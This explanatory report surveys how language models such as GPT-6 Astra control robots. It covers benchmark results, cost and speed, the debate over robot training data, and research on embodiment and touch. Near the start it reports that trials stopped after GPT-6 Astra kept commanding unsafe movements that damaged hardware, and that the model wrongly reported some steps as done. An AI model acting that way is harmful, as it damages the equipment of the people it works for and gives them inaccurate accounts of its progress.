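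Retrying a failed task is harder on real robots than in simulation. A gripper that touched the table while folding thin cloth could trigger a protective stop, which usually ended the trial. Another attempt stopped when repeated tries at grasping an object heated the robot hand to 62°C, the limit the model had set for itself. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* reports halting physical trials after 33 recordings because GPT-6 Astra kept commanding unsafe movements, which damaged the hardware.

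Some of the successes also depended on human preparation. On a robot with many-jointed hands, GPT-6 Astra failed all three grasps when it had to control the fingers itself, but succeeded in all three when people had written the grasping movements in advance.

### Three recurring failures

In simulation, three kinds of failure remained even when the model had notes and many more steps than usual.

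The first error was misjudging whether a step had worked. When GPT-6 Astra had to hang mugs on pegs, one mug's handle overlapped a peg in the head camera's image, and the model treated this as proof that the mug was hanging there. It did not check that the peg went through the handle, and the mug ended up on the table. In a jigsaw task, the model reported that the pieces formed the required rectangle. When the attempt did not end, the model kept adjusting the pieces and pulled them apart again.

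Other mistakes were irreversible. In one attempt, a cup tipped over early and spilled its liquid onto the table. GPT-6 Astra set the cup upright and kept pouring, although the spill had already made success impossible. In another attempt, a peg fell to the floor, out of the arms' reach.

The model also undid its own progress. It had stored a laptop and hung a pair of headphones on their stand, which was nearly the whole task. It then went back to adjust one earcup, pulled the headphones off the stand and never hung them up again.

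*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such errors are by examining individual actions on 12 object-handling benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra had to state the purpose of each action, and another instance of the model judged from the pictures whether the action had achieved it. The researchers checked these judgments against human labels for 400 actions.

Half of the successful attempts contained at least one failed action. The model recovered from 57.7% of its failed actions, usually within ten more actions. The most common problems were failed grasps and, on tasks with tight tolerances, poor alignment of parts.

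Only 0.2% of the failed actions involved the wrong object, category or order. This figure may understate the model's planning errors, because Du and colleagues compared each action with the model's own stated purpose. If the model decided to pick up the wrong cup and did so, the action counted as a success. Wrong purposes may help explain why a quarter of the attempts without a failed action still failed, although some of those attempts may have run out of steps.

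### The cost in tokens and hours

GPT-6 Astra is slow even on tasks it nearly always completes. An attempt took 53 minutes and about a million tokens on LIBERO-Long++, and nearly two hours and about nine million tokens on LIBERO-Ultra-Long. Most of these were input tokens that the model had already processed, which are cheaper. The researchers estimate a cost of roughly $1 per million tokens, or about $1 per attempt on LIBERO-Long++ and $9 on LIBERO-Ultra-Long.

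Nearly all of this time is computation. RoboDojo's normal step limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement, depending on the task, while the model computed for an average of 55 minutes. A real humanoid robot stood still for about 90% of each run while the model computed what to do, and a single object-handling trial took more than an hour.

In most simulations, the world pauses while the model thinks. The researchers also built a simulated apartment in which time keeps running. There, GPT-6 Astra watched an egg cook and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but it didn't turn it off until about 90 seconds after that point, when the egg was charred.

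### Independent tests

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) presents AA-Robotics-Sim, which followed AA-Robotics, a test with real robot arms. The models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of the ten tasks, a model gets five practice attempts and keeps only the notes and code it has written. It then makes ten scored attempts in rooms with different layouts and lighting.

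| Model | Score out of 100 | Full successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt at three tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor belt. Results on the household tasks were much worse. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. An average of 71 therefore includes both tasks the best model always completes and tasks no model can do reliably.

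Scores have been lower on real robot arms. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on six RoboDojo tasks with a two-armed robot. Models could take at most 40 actions per attempt. The best models averaged 45% to 48%, mostly from partly finished tasks.

The stronger and weaker models also differed in how they judged whether they were holding an object. In one task, the models had to stack bowls too wide to grip except by the edge. The edge was so thin that the gripper's reading was the same whether or not it held a bowl. The five stronger models tested their grip by lifting, and completed the task in at least 70% of attempts. The four weaker models often misread the gripper and let go of bowls they were holding, and none succeeded in more than 25% of attempts. None of the nine models could reliably stand up fallen bottles, but the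 bottles lay near the limit of the arms' reach, which made the task unusually hard.

Leet and colleagues calculated that the best score doubled every 54 days between July and October 2026. That rate can't continue for long on this test, because a score of 48% can double only once. Speed and cost improved even faster over the same months. The best rate of completing parts of tasks rose 4.4-fold, and the lowest cost per part fell to about a sixth.

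Robots' Last Exam, released on November 28, tests models on 16 complete jobs in simulation, such as making a latte and scanning goods at a checkout, without step-by-step instructions. The Chinese technology news site Sina (新浪科技) reported the first results in *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026). When the models controlled two free-floating grippers, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. All nine models scored zero when they controlled a two-armed mobile robot.

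Each model had only one attempt at each workflow, so most individual comparisons are weak. A model that completes one workflow in 16 on average would score zero about a third of the time by chance. Claude Fable 5.2's drop from five to zero, however, is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The models did much better on short parts of the same jobs. Claude Opus 5.5 completed nearly half of 80 separate subtasks, each starting from a correct position. In a full workflow, each step starts from the result of the previous one, so if the robot doesn't press the coffee firmly enough, it can spoil the drink several steps later. Full workflows also took a lot of time and computation, averaging about five hours and 54 million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2.

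### Programs that run without the model

A language model can avoid much of this delay by writing code for the movements in advance. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote tools, such as one for a complete pick-and-place movement. A second model chose a tool, looked at the result and chose again. Across five RoboDojo tasks and four models, the average success rate rose from 18.0% with direct control to 53.0% with the tools.

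Block swapping contributed a large share of that gain. The tools included a procedure made for that task, and success rose from zero to between 80% and 100%. Average success on the other four tasks rose from 22.5% to 42.5%.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 still did better when they could make decisions during the attempt. With the same tools, they succeeded 56% of the time when they could choose what to do after each tool call, and 24% of the time when they had to write the whole program before the robot moved. Each model made only 25 attempts with each method, but the difference is large.

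ACE-CaP-0 had much better results with programs that ran on their own. As EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) describes, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program for each of eight tasks on a real two-armed robot. Each program then ran unchanged for 30 trials without the model. It could still respond to what the cameras showed, but only by rules fixed in advance. The programs succeeded in 92.1% of trials. The lowest result was 25 of 30, for packing bread. The average trial took between one minute and just over two, depending on the task.

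The programs inserted a charger in all 30 trials, while GPT-6 Astra had failed all 11 of its plug insertions under live control. The two results are not directly comparable because the robots, plugs and models were different. But the charger trials do show that a language model can produce precise movements if it can work on them beforehand.

That preparation is the main difference from the programs that Ge and colleagues tested. The ACE-CaP team gave Claude Opus 5.5 written guidance and demonstrations, and the model tested its revisions in simulation and on the real robot. People could help reset the scene up to ten times per task during development. The team did not test the finished programs under new conditions, and it has not yet established whether a second round of development would produce equally good programs.

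## Is the cause a shortage of data?

Many roboticists attribute the slow progress to a lack of training data. Experiments up to 2026 give this explanation considerable support, because models usually got better at spatial questions and at handling objects when researchers supplied more data of the right kind. The explanation fits less well with results from autumn 2026, when general language models overtook specialised ones on several robot benchmarks with no known increase in robot recordings large enough to account for it.

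### The argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Skill at a kind of task grows with the amount of relevant training data.
2. Text is plentiful.
3. Recordings of robot actions are scarce and expensive.
4. Other data, such as text and ordinary video, cannot replace those recordings.
5. Physical skills therefore lag behind skill at text tasks.

The fourth premise is easy to overlook, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

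Few people dispute that robot data is scarce. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Training General Robots for Any Task*, two researchers from Physical Intelligence explain that the internet has no free supply of robot actions, so the company has to create its own. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI closed its first robotics team in 2020 and that co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later gave limited robot data as one of the reasons. The expense of collecting data comes mainly from labour. A person usually has to steer the robot through every movement, so an hour of data takes at least an hour of skilled work.

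### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025, Science Robotics) estimates that one person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings, which many robots and operators had produced in less than a year. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots would take 100,000 years.

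The calculation assumes that the rate of data collection never increases. If researchers recorded one year of data in the first year and doubled the amount every year after that, they would pass 100,000 years in total in the seventeenth year. Collection has sped up. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a paper by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi about its own model, reports more than 100,000 hours of training data, or over 11 years.

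The choice of what to count as data changes the answer even more.

| What counts as data | Amount | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Largest robot dataset in 2025 | about 1 year | 100,000 times |
| Training data of *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | over 11 years | under 9,000 times |
| Recordings from Ambi Robotics' package sorters | 22 years | about 4,500 times |
| Video on YouTube | 35,000 years | about 3 times |

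Including YouTube almost closes the gap, but Goldberg rejects this solution because software cannot yet recover the exact movements of fingers and objects from two-dimensional video. Simulation could supply any amount of data, and he accepts that it works well for robots that walk or fly, but he considers it unreliable for handling objects because contact and friction are hard to model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

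Years of recording are also a poor measure of how varied the data is. Ambi's robots collected 22 years of data by sorting more than 100 million packages, and that data will not teach a robot to fold a shirt. Goldberg also assumes that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot, but nobody has shown that it does.

Goldberg thinks learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and he does not expect it to take 100,000 years. Meanwhile, he recommends that companies combine it with conventional engineering to build robots that are useful now and collect data as they work. He co-founded Ambi, which follows this strategy, so he has a commercial interest in the recommendation. Other roboticists disagree about how far to rely on data, and The Robot Report describes a companion article that summarises their debate.

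### Millions of extra spatial questions

Spatial questions allow a cleaner test of whether a shortage of data is slowing progress, because software can easily generate them from 3D scans. In *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained existing open models, without changing their design, on about 8.5 million questions with answers. They called the resulting models SenseNova-SI.

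About 0.6 million of the questions were general ones about pictures, and 3.3 million came from existing spatial datasets. The researchers generated the other 4.5 million from annotated 3D scenes. They focused on changes of viewpoint, which earlier datasets had mostly neglected. A question might ask which object in a second photograph is the one marked in the first, or how the camera moved between the two.

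The table shows the effect on InternVL3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Before | After | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 42.1 | 68.8 | 55.0 | 79.2 |
| MindCube | 41.5 | 85.7 | 56.3 | 94.5 |
| ViewSpatial | 38.7 | 54.7 | 45.6 | not reported |
| MMSI-Bench | 28.0 | 43.3 | 41.8 | 97.2 |
| SITE | 41.1 | 47.7 | 61.9 | 67.5 |
| BLINK | 53.5 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 95.7 |
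| 3DSR | 44.3 | 55.5 | 60.3 | 95.7 |
| EmbSpatial | 76.3 | 72.0 | 81.6 | 90.3 |

The small model outscored GPT-5 on four of the eight benchmarks after about three days of extra training. GPT-5's weakness on those four therefore probably came from what it had learned, not from a limit on what such models can learn.

Some of the improvement is specific to the tests. The training data included MindCube's training questions, though not its test questions, and the gain was only 6.6 points on SITE, which the researchers chose to test generalisation. A large amount of narrow data can also raise one spatial score and lower another. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained InternVL3-8B on a single dataset of 590,000 spatial questions. The model reached 64.0 on VSI-Bench but fell to 26.7 on MindCube, below the 33.0 expected from guessing.

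The SenseNova-SI model also scored 52.5 on MindCube without the images, which means it had learned to exploit patterns in the wording. It scored 33 points higher with the images, so most of its advantage over guessing still came from them.

The gains shrank as the researchers added more data. A version with 2 billion parameters did about as well as the larger one on several skills but much worse on changes of viewpoint, perhaps because it was too small to learn them. Cai and colleagues conclude that more data alone is unlikely to bring models to human level. Results on MMSI-Bench, for which experts wrote every question by hand, support this conclusion. After correction for guessing, the trained model scored 0.24 and people scored 0.96.

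Models that get better at answering spatial questions may also get better at controlling robots. Without any robot training, the SenseNova-SI model succeeded in 33.3% of tasks with a simulated arm, compared with 20.8% for the original model and 45.8% for GPT-4o. The first two percentages are consistent with 16 and 10 successes in 48 tasks, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

More data can even make a model worse if the data lacks necessary information. When Zhang and colleagues added five more collections of indoor scenes and objects to the training data of their 3D detection model, its score on the original scenes fell from 45.7 to 35.4. The collections came from cameras with different focal lengths, which the model had no way to determine.

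### How robot skill grows with demonstrations

For handling objects, variety matters more than the number of recordings. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured how well policies worked in new places and with new objects. The results fit a power law:

1 − s = βX^α

Here, s is the score on a scale from 0 to 1, and X is the number of training environments, training objects, or pairs of the two. β and α are constants fitted to the data, and α is negative, so the shortfall shrinks as X grows. For example, if α were −0.5, halving the shortfall would take four times as many environments, and cutting it to a tenth would take a hundred times as many. Adding demonstrations without adding environments or objects had no such clear effect.

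For the task of putting a computer mouse in its place, the fitted curve predicts that a score of 0.99 would require 1,191 pairs of environments and objects. This is a long extrapolation, because the experiments used at most 32 environments. If the curve held that far and each pair needed 50 recordings of 20 seconds, the task would require about 330 hours of data. A thousand such skills would require about 38 years of data if the robot had to learn each from scratch, which is a lot to collect but far less than 100,000 years.

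Studies from 2026 mostly measure data in hours. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) presents LingBot-VLA, which its developers trained on recordings from nine types of robot. In their own tests, success rates rose steadily as they increased the data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with no sign of levelling off. Xiaomi's researchers also found steady gains up to about 20,000 hours, using recordings of people operating hand-held grippers without a robot. However, they measured how accurately the model predicted movements in new recordings, which only indirectly indicates whether a robot will finish a task.

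In tests with 250 to 5,000 hours of robot data, *UniWAM* (2026) reports a log-linear relation between the model's prediction error and the hours of training data, meaning that each doubling of the data lowers the error by about the same amount. Success on real robots improved as the error fell. Progress at a constant rate would therefore require exponential growth in data, which is possible for text already on the internet but hard when people have to make every recording.

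These experiments mainly test how well a policy copes with new objects, places and tasks. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats precision as a largely separate problem. A policy can recognise plugs it has never seen before and still miss the socket by two millimetres, because recordings of other tasks do not show it how to make the final adjustment.

### Learning from video of people

Recent experiments weaken Goldberg's case against video. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) kept the robot data fixed and varied the amount of human video used beforehand. Ordinary video contains no robot commands, so the study compared substitutes for them. One was an estimate of how the person's hands moved. Another was a latent action, a short code that a separate model produced by compressing the change between two frames. The robot model then learned to predict that code.

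| Hours of human video | With hand motion | With LAPT-Scale's latent actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 | 58.3% | 63.3% |
| 3,000 | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| 5,000 | 55.0% | 85.0% |

Each figure is the success rate over 60 trials on a real robot. The rise from 55% to 85% is too large to be chance. With hand motion, the whole gain disappeared at 5,000 hours. These results are erratic, with success on a task with a cup going from 50% to 100% and then down to 40%, but they are consistent with Goldberg's warning that hand tracking is poor. Latent actions apparently avoid this problem because they don't require exact finger positions.

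Two other papers also found that more data improved performance. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) trained the vision component of a robot policy on first-person video. The policy's average success rate was 50.0% with a fifth of the video, 61.1% with half and 77.8% with all of it. *RotVLA* (2026) found that public robot datasets improved its model and adding a collection of human video improved it further.

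In the UniWAM experiments, human video began to help only once the training data reached about 1,000 hours. Perhaps a model needs a minimum amount of data before it can relate human hands to robot grippers. If so, small early experiments would have made video look less useful than it is.

### The jump in autumn 2026

The sudden rise in robot skill came with a new language model, GPT-6 Astra, which scored far higher on RoboDojo than GPT-5.5. If robot recordings were the limit, that rise should have followed a sudden increase in recordings. Public robot datasets did grow during 2026, but the specialised models that rely on such data kept improving at their earlier, slower rate.

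GPT-6 Astra also needed very few demonstrations at test time. Given one demonstration per task, it beat π0.5 on EBench. RoboLab provides no demonstrations, and Nvidia found in October that an agent based on GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 74.8% of the benchmark's simulated tasks, compared with 51.0% for the best specialised model (Radar Digital, *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers*, 2026).

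These results count strongly against the claim that a system must learn from a huge number of robot recordings before it can control a robot, but they do not show that recordings are useless. Yao and colleagues report that on EBench's tabletop tasks, which don't require driving the robot's base, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 20.0% of the time when it controlled the arms itself, while the specialised policy Qwen-RobotManip succeeded 50.0% of the time. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT quoted by O'Shei (2026) in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, says that companies with robots on factory floors collect site-specific data that general datasets cannot reproduce.

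Defenders of the data explanation can reply that OpenAI and its competitors may have trained their models on undisclosed robot data, or that the models may have learned robot control from general training data that contains no robots.

### Undisclosed robot training

OpenAI had the means to collect robot data. 凤凰网's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026), citing an investigation by Business Insider, describes a laboratory in San Francisco that OpenAI began building in February 2025. By January 2026, about 100 people worked there in three shifts. They guided robot arms with small 3D-printed copies, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI is Training Robots in Secret*. If each person recorded four hours a day on 250 days a year, the laboratory would produce 100,000 hours of data a year, about as much as Xiaomi's entire dataset.

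It is unknown whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on any of these recordings. OpenAI told Shao that at the start of 2026 its researchers had expected to build robot control on video models such as Sora, but changed their plans after finding that general models could control robots directly. In November 2026 the company disbanded its robotics team and moved the researchers into its main research group. This account suggests that the skill surprised OpenAI, which would be odd if the company had trained the model intensively for it. But a modest amount of robot training could also have produced surprisingly good results.

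OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written for the European Union, does not establish whether the model was trained on robot data. It lists text, images, audio and video. OpenAI left the box for other types of data unticked, and robot joint angles might belong in that category. However, a developer can write robot commands as text and store demonstrations as video, so the unticked box is weak evidence that robot data was absent. The summary also mentions data made by OpenAI and its suppliers for "a wide variety of tasks", and synthetic data for areas where specialised data is scarce. Both descriptions are broad enough to include robot simulations.

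Playground suspected, from its comparison with coding skill, that developers had begun to train models for robot control. But robot skill was already rising before September. In Anthropic's suite of robot tests, scores rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April 2026. Better general models explain steady improvement at a second company more easily than one secret dataset does, although Anthropic might also have trained on robot tasks.

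### Relevant data without robots

General training can replace some robot demonstrations. *ScaleVLA* (2026) built robot policies on language models of different sizes and trained each on the same demonstrations. With five demonstrations per task, the success rate on one part of LIBERO was 39.4% with a 2-billion-parameter model and 77.4% with a 552-billion-parameter model. Because the robot data was the same, the larger model's advantage came from its size and its earlier general training. The gap usually narrowed with more demonstrations, as one would expect if general knowledge and robot data partly substitute for each other.

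The experiment does not show which general data helped. One candidate is training to operate computers. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) notes that people first wondered about the model's robot skills because it was so good at 3D modelling. OpenAI had launched it with demonstrations that included designs for a circuit board and a car transmission. Designing a transmission on a screen and controlling a gripper both require a model to choose exact positions and angles, look at the result and correct it. Software can also check many of these designs automatically, so developers can generate many practice tasks without paying anyone to move a robot arm.

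Video is a less convincing source of data on physical tasks than its quantity suggests. OpenAI reports more than a million hours of it, but the same document says that the video was represented partly by transcripts, captions or other text. A transcript of a cooking programme contains the recipe but very little about how hard to grip an egg.

This reply defends the data explanation by changing it. The original version predicted that robots would improve when robot recordings became plentiful, which proved wrong. The new version is only that the models lacked relevant data of some kind. Unless its supporters specify in advance which data are relevant, they can credit any improvement to something in the training mixture, and it will seem to confirm the explanation.

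### How to tell the two replies apart

Fuller disclosure would resolve much of the uncertainty. Developers could state whether any stage of training, including reinforcement learning, used robot recordings or simulated robots, and how many hours or attempts this involved. They could also state whether the model was trained on RoboDojo, LIBERO or other public robot benchmarks. The European form does not require any of these details.

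A developer could test this more directly by training two copies of a model in the same way, except that one would receive no robot data. If both controlled robots equally well, undisclosed robot data could not be the main cause. It almost certainly would be the main cause if the copy trained without robot data performed only at GPT-5.5's level. The test would be expensive with a leading model, but a smaller one might be enough.

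Researchers outside the companies could run the opposite experiment on an open model whose training data they know. They would add data on computer use and 3D design, exclude anything related to robots, and measure whether robot control improved. SenseNova-SI's trial with the simulated arm was a limited test of this kind, with spatial questions as the added data.

With closed models, outsiders can only look for indirect signs. They could test a model on a newly invented robot with unusual joints, or reverse the meaning of some commands and explain the change in the instructions. These changes should hurt skill learned from recordings of particular robots more than a general ability to judge positions and correct mistakes. Of the systems compared in EBench, GPT-6 Astra had the success rate that varied least across unfamiliar objects, unfamiliar backgrounds and reworded instructions. It also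 carried out a new combined instruction that two specialised policies failed. These results suggest a general ability, but private training on thousands of varied simulated robots could also produce them.

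## Is the cause the lack of a body?

Text and video record what happens in the world, but a system that learns only from them never pushes an object and sees the result. Some researchers believe that this is why physical skills improved slowly. Their argument often combines three separate claims:

- Learning by acting: a system must learn from the results of its own movements.
- Senses: a system needs more than sight, above all touch.
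- A body during the test: a system must be able to move and handle things while it works on the problem.

These claims have different consequences. If learning by acting is essential, a trained model will not become skilful by being connected to a robot. If the problem is a missing sense, adding a sensor should help the same model. If the model only needs a body during the test, it should do better when it can move around a scene than when it answers questions about a recording of it.

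### Where the idea comes from

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests and at draughts, but could not match a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He explained this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, by arguing that evolution had refined sensing and movement over hundreds of millions of years but had produced abstract reasoning only recently. That would explain why physical skills are hard to reproduce, but it doesn't show that a machine needs a body to learn them.

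Rodney Brooks, another roboticist, argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that researchers should build complete robots that sense and act in the real world, starting with simple behaviour and adding more in layers. A robot could then check the world itself instead of relying on a detailed internal model. But engineers designed the behaviour of his early robots, so those robots are stronger evidence that interaction is useful than that robots need to learn from it. His essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) argues that robots will not become dexterous by learning from videos of people, because the videos contain no record of what the hands felt.

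In the classic experiment on learning by acting, from 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, except for about three hours a day, which the kittens spent in pairs in a round enclosure. One kitten walked in a harness, and a mechanical linkage moved a gondola carrying the other. Both saw nearly the same changes in view, but only the walking kitten caused them. The kittens that walked later put out their paws as a surface approached and avoided an apparent drop. The carried kittens did neither reliably, though they recovered after about two days of moving freely in the light.

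The experiment is good evidence that kittens learn to guide their movements by sight only if they move themselves. It did not test whether the kittens knew that one solid object cannot pass through another, which is closer to what IntPhys 2 measures.

### LeCun and Li ask for world models

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, is a prominent critic of relying on language models, but he does not argue that a system must learn mainly through a body. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he asks how machines can learn to predict and act largely by observation, since trial and error in the real world is expensive and dangerous. He proposes a world model that predicts in the way V-JEPA does. V-JEPA 2, which he helped develop, learned from more than a million hours of video, then needed only about 62 hours of robot recordings to plan simple arm movements. When LeCun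 announced his departure from Meta in November 2025, he said his new company would build systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and co-founder of World Labs, also calls for world models. Her essay *From Words to Worlds* (November 2025) says that they should generate consistent scenes, accept many kinds of input, and predict what follows from an action. The action can take place in a simulation, so they don't require a physical body. Li describes robotics as an important use for world models, which could give robots simulated places to practise.

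Both therefore believe that language models lack something important, but neither claims in these texts that a robot body is needed to learn it. Their proposals are closer to the data explanation than to the claim about learning by acting.

### Video from children's head cameras

In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (December 2025), Su, LeGris and colleagues tested whether V-JEPA would learn more about physics from what children see. They trained it on 472 hours of video from head cameras that three children wore for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. They then tested V-JEPA and three other models on pairs of clips from IntPhys 2.

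| Model | Training material | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Children's video, 472 hours | 50% |
| VideoMAE | Children's video | 53% |
| V-JEPA | Online tutorials, 128 hours | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1.73 million hours of video, plus images | 52% |

With 506 pairs, the standard error is about two percentage points, so none of the models was clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing, and their ranking means little. The scores are also slightly inflated because each is the best of several settings, as in the original IntPhys 2 tests. The paper puts the children's video at 0.01% of the volume of V-JEPA 2's training data, but the hours it reports give a share closer to 0.03%.

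This null result only weakly supports the view that learning physics requires more than watching. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day sees about 4,400 hours in a year, but the recordings of each child cover only 137 to 194 hours, or roughly 11 to 16 waking days. A larger collection might teach the model more. V-JEPA 2 also scored near chance after training on a far larger collection, so the test could not show much about which kind of video was better.

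The experiment also lacked the most important comparison for studying learning by acting, because no model controlled its own movements as the walking kitten did. The children controlled where the camera went, and the model received only the pictures, like the carried kitten. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is small and purely visual, and suggest using recordings that include the camera's motion. Training one copy of a model with the motion data and another without it would be a more direct test, although neither copy would choose its own movements.

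### Does GPT-6 Astra know how a robot moves?

A model that had practised extensively with a robot arm might be expected to know which joint movements produce a given motion. *Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra for this knowledge in November 2026, running 20 of RoboLab's simulated tasks three times under each condition.

When the model had to give joint angles, it usually wrote code to calculate them from the gripper's position (inverse kinematics), and produced them directly only about 30% of the time. The researchers then forbade this calculation. In a separate test, they required the model to specify every step of a movement instead of giving a target and letting software fill in the path.

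| Form of command | With help from software | Without help |
|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | 43.3% | 20.0% |
| Changes in joint angles | 48.3% | 16.7% |
| Movement of 8 steps | 58.3% | 40.0% |
| Movement of 15 steps | 43.3% | 33.3% |

The model evidently has some ability to work with joints and trajectories, since it completed some tasks without help. But it did better when it only had to specify where the gripper should go. With 60 attempts per condition, the ten-point drop on 15-step movements could be chance, but the drops with joint angles are too large to be.

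Wu and colleagues conclude that the model's success depends mainly on how well it estimates where objects are. Sharper images reduced its average location error from 14 to 9 centimetres and raised its success rate from 65.0% to 83.3%. An error of 9 centimetres would still make most grasps fail, but in the recorded attempts the model often missed at first, then looked again and corrected the position.

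This conclusion is plausible but not fully established. The researchers note that the model may have trouble producing long lists of numbers, which would lower its scores even if it understood the movement. Success rose only from about 44% to 50% when the model was asked for the gripper's final destination instead of a nearby target, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model's poor control of joint angles also doesn't rule out undisclosed robot training, because a developer could have trained it on gripper positions instead.

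### One model in many bodies

In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, the same model controlled eight physical robots, including single arms, wheeled robots and a humanoid, without training for any particular robot or task. This is strong evidence against the claim that a system must learn through a body before it can control one, unless OpenAI had given the model extensive undisclosed practice with robots.

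A weaker version of the claim could still be true. Reinforcement learning on programming and computer use also lets a model learn from the results of its own actions, though those actions aren't physical. The robots also came with some bodily skills, such as walking, which existing controllers handled on the humanoid.

Physical practice might help with the remaining failures. In the study's simulated apartment, GPT-6 Astra had no demonstrations and had difficulty working out how unfamiliar mechanisms operated and where to position its body to use them. People often learn these things by trying, but a demonstration might also teach them, so practice may not be necessary.

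Having a body during the test can help a model by giving it better views. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the share of GPT-6 Astra's position estimates that were within 5 centimetres rose from 28% to 48% after it moved the gripper towards the object. But people do very well on IntPhys 2 and on the layout questions in VSI-Bench by watching recordings, so a body is not needed during these tests. The ability to act is also not always enough. GPT-5.2 gained little on mental rotation when it had a tool for turning the objects, because it did not use the tool effectively.

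### Adding touch alone

GPT-6 Astra's failures to insert plugs and its mistakes about whether an object was properly in place are what one would expect from a system without touch. But they could also have happened because the cameras didn't show the point of contact, or because the model was too slow. It takes seconds to make a decision, and contact can change within hundredths of a second.

A good experiment would keep the model, tasks and instructions the same and vary three things independently: touch readings, a close camera view, and automatic control that reacts quickly to force. If touch readings helped even with a good view and fast control, the lack of touch would be a limitation in itself. If a better view removed the benefit, touch would mainly have been replacing visual information. Several groups tested parts of this design in autumn 2026, but none varied all three on a real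 robot.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, added touch while keeping the scenes, demonstrations and cameras the same. The simulated sensors produced images of how the fingertips deformed. Average success rose from 76.3% to 93.8% on the eight tasks of UniVTAC, but only from 80.6% to 81.8% on the 11 tasks of OpenViTac. A likely reason for the difference is that every OpenViTac task has a wrist camera, while six of the UniVTAC tasks have only a fixed one. Touch raised the average from 71.7% to 93.3% on those six tasks, and from 90% to 95% on the two that also have a wrist camera.

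Touch therefore seems to help most when the view is poor. The evidence is not conclusive, because the tasks differ in other ways and most had only ten scenes. The model also used vision in place of touch. In some attempts to judge an object's weight, it loosened its grip and watched whether the object slipped.

Touch had a much larger effect on one precise task. *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision-Tactile-Language-Action Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on inserting a tube into a hole, in the same 100 simulated set-ups with and without touch. The model succeeded in 99% of attempts with touch and 31% without. In an example without touch, it kept pressing down and retrying at almost the same angle, while with touch it tried other directions until the tube went in. The written guidance also differed between the two conditions, but this alone is unlikely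 to explain a difference of 68 percentage points.

The format of the touch readings also matters. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured a success rate of 14% on five UniVTAC tasks with vision alone and 16% with touch alone. Adding touch images to vision raised the rate to 30%, and adding the forces as text instead of images raised it to 50%. This suggests that a model can receive the information it needs and still fail to interpret it.

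Examples of what contact should feel like can help agents interpret touch. *Embodied Task Agents Can Perform Fine Manipulation through Tactile In-Context Learning* (Wang, Huai and colleagues, 2026) reports 400 simulated attempts under each of four conditions.

| Information given to the model | Average success |
|---|---|
| Vision, no demonstrations | 3.00% |
| Vision and touch, no demonstrations | 6.25% |
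| Vision and touch, with demonstrations of sight and movement | 15.75% |
| The same, with touch also recorded in the demonstrations | 24.00% |

Current touch readings helped only slightly by themselves, but they helped more when the model could compare them with what the sensors on an expert's robot had recorded during each movement. This supports the view that touch has to be learned from experience, although the experience here was a recording of another robot's actions rather than the model's own practice.

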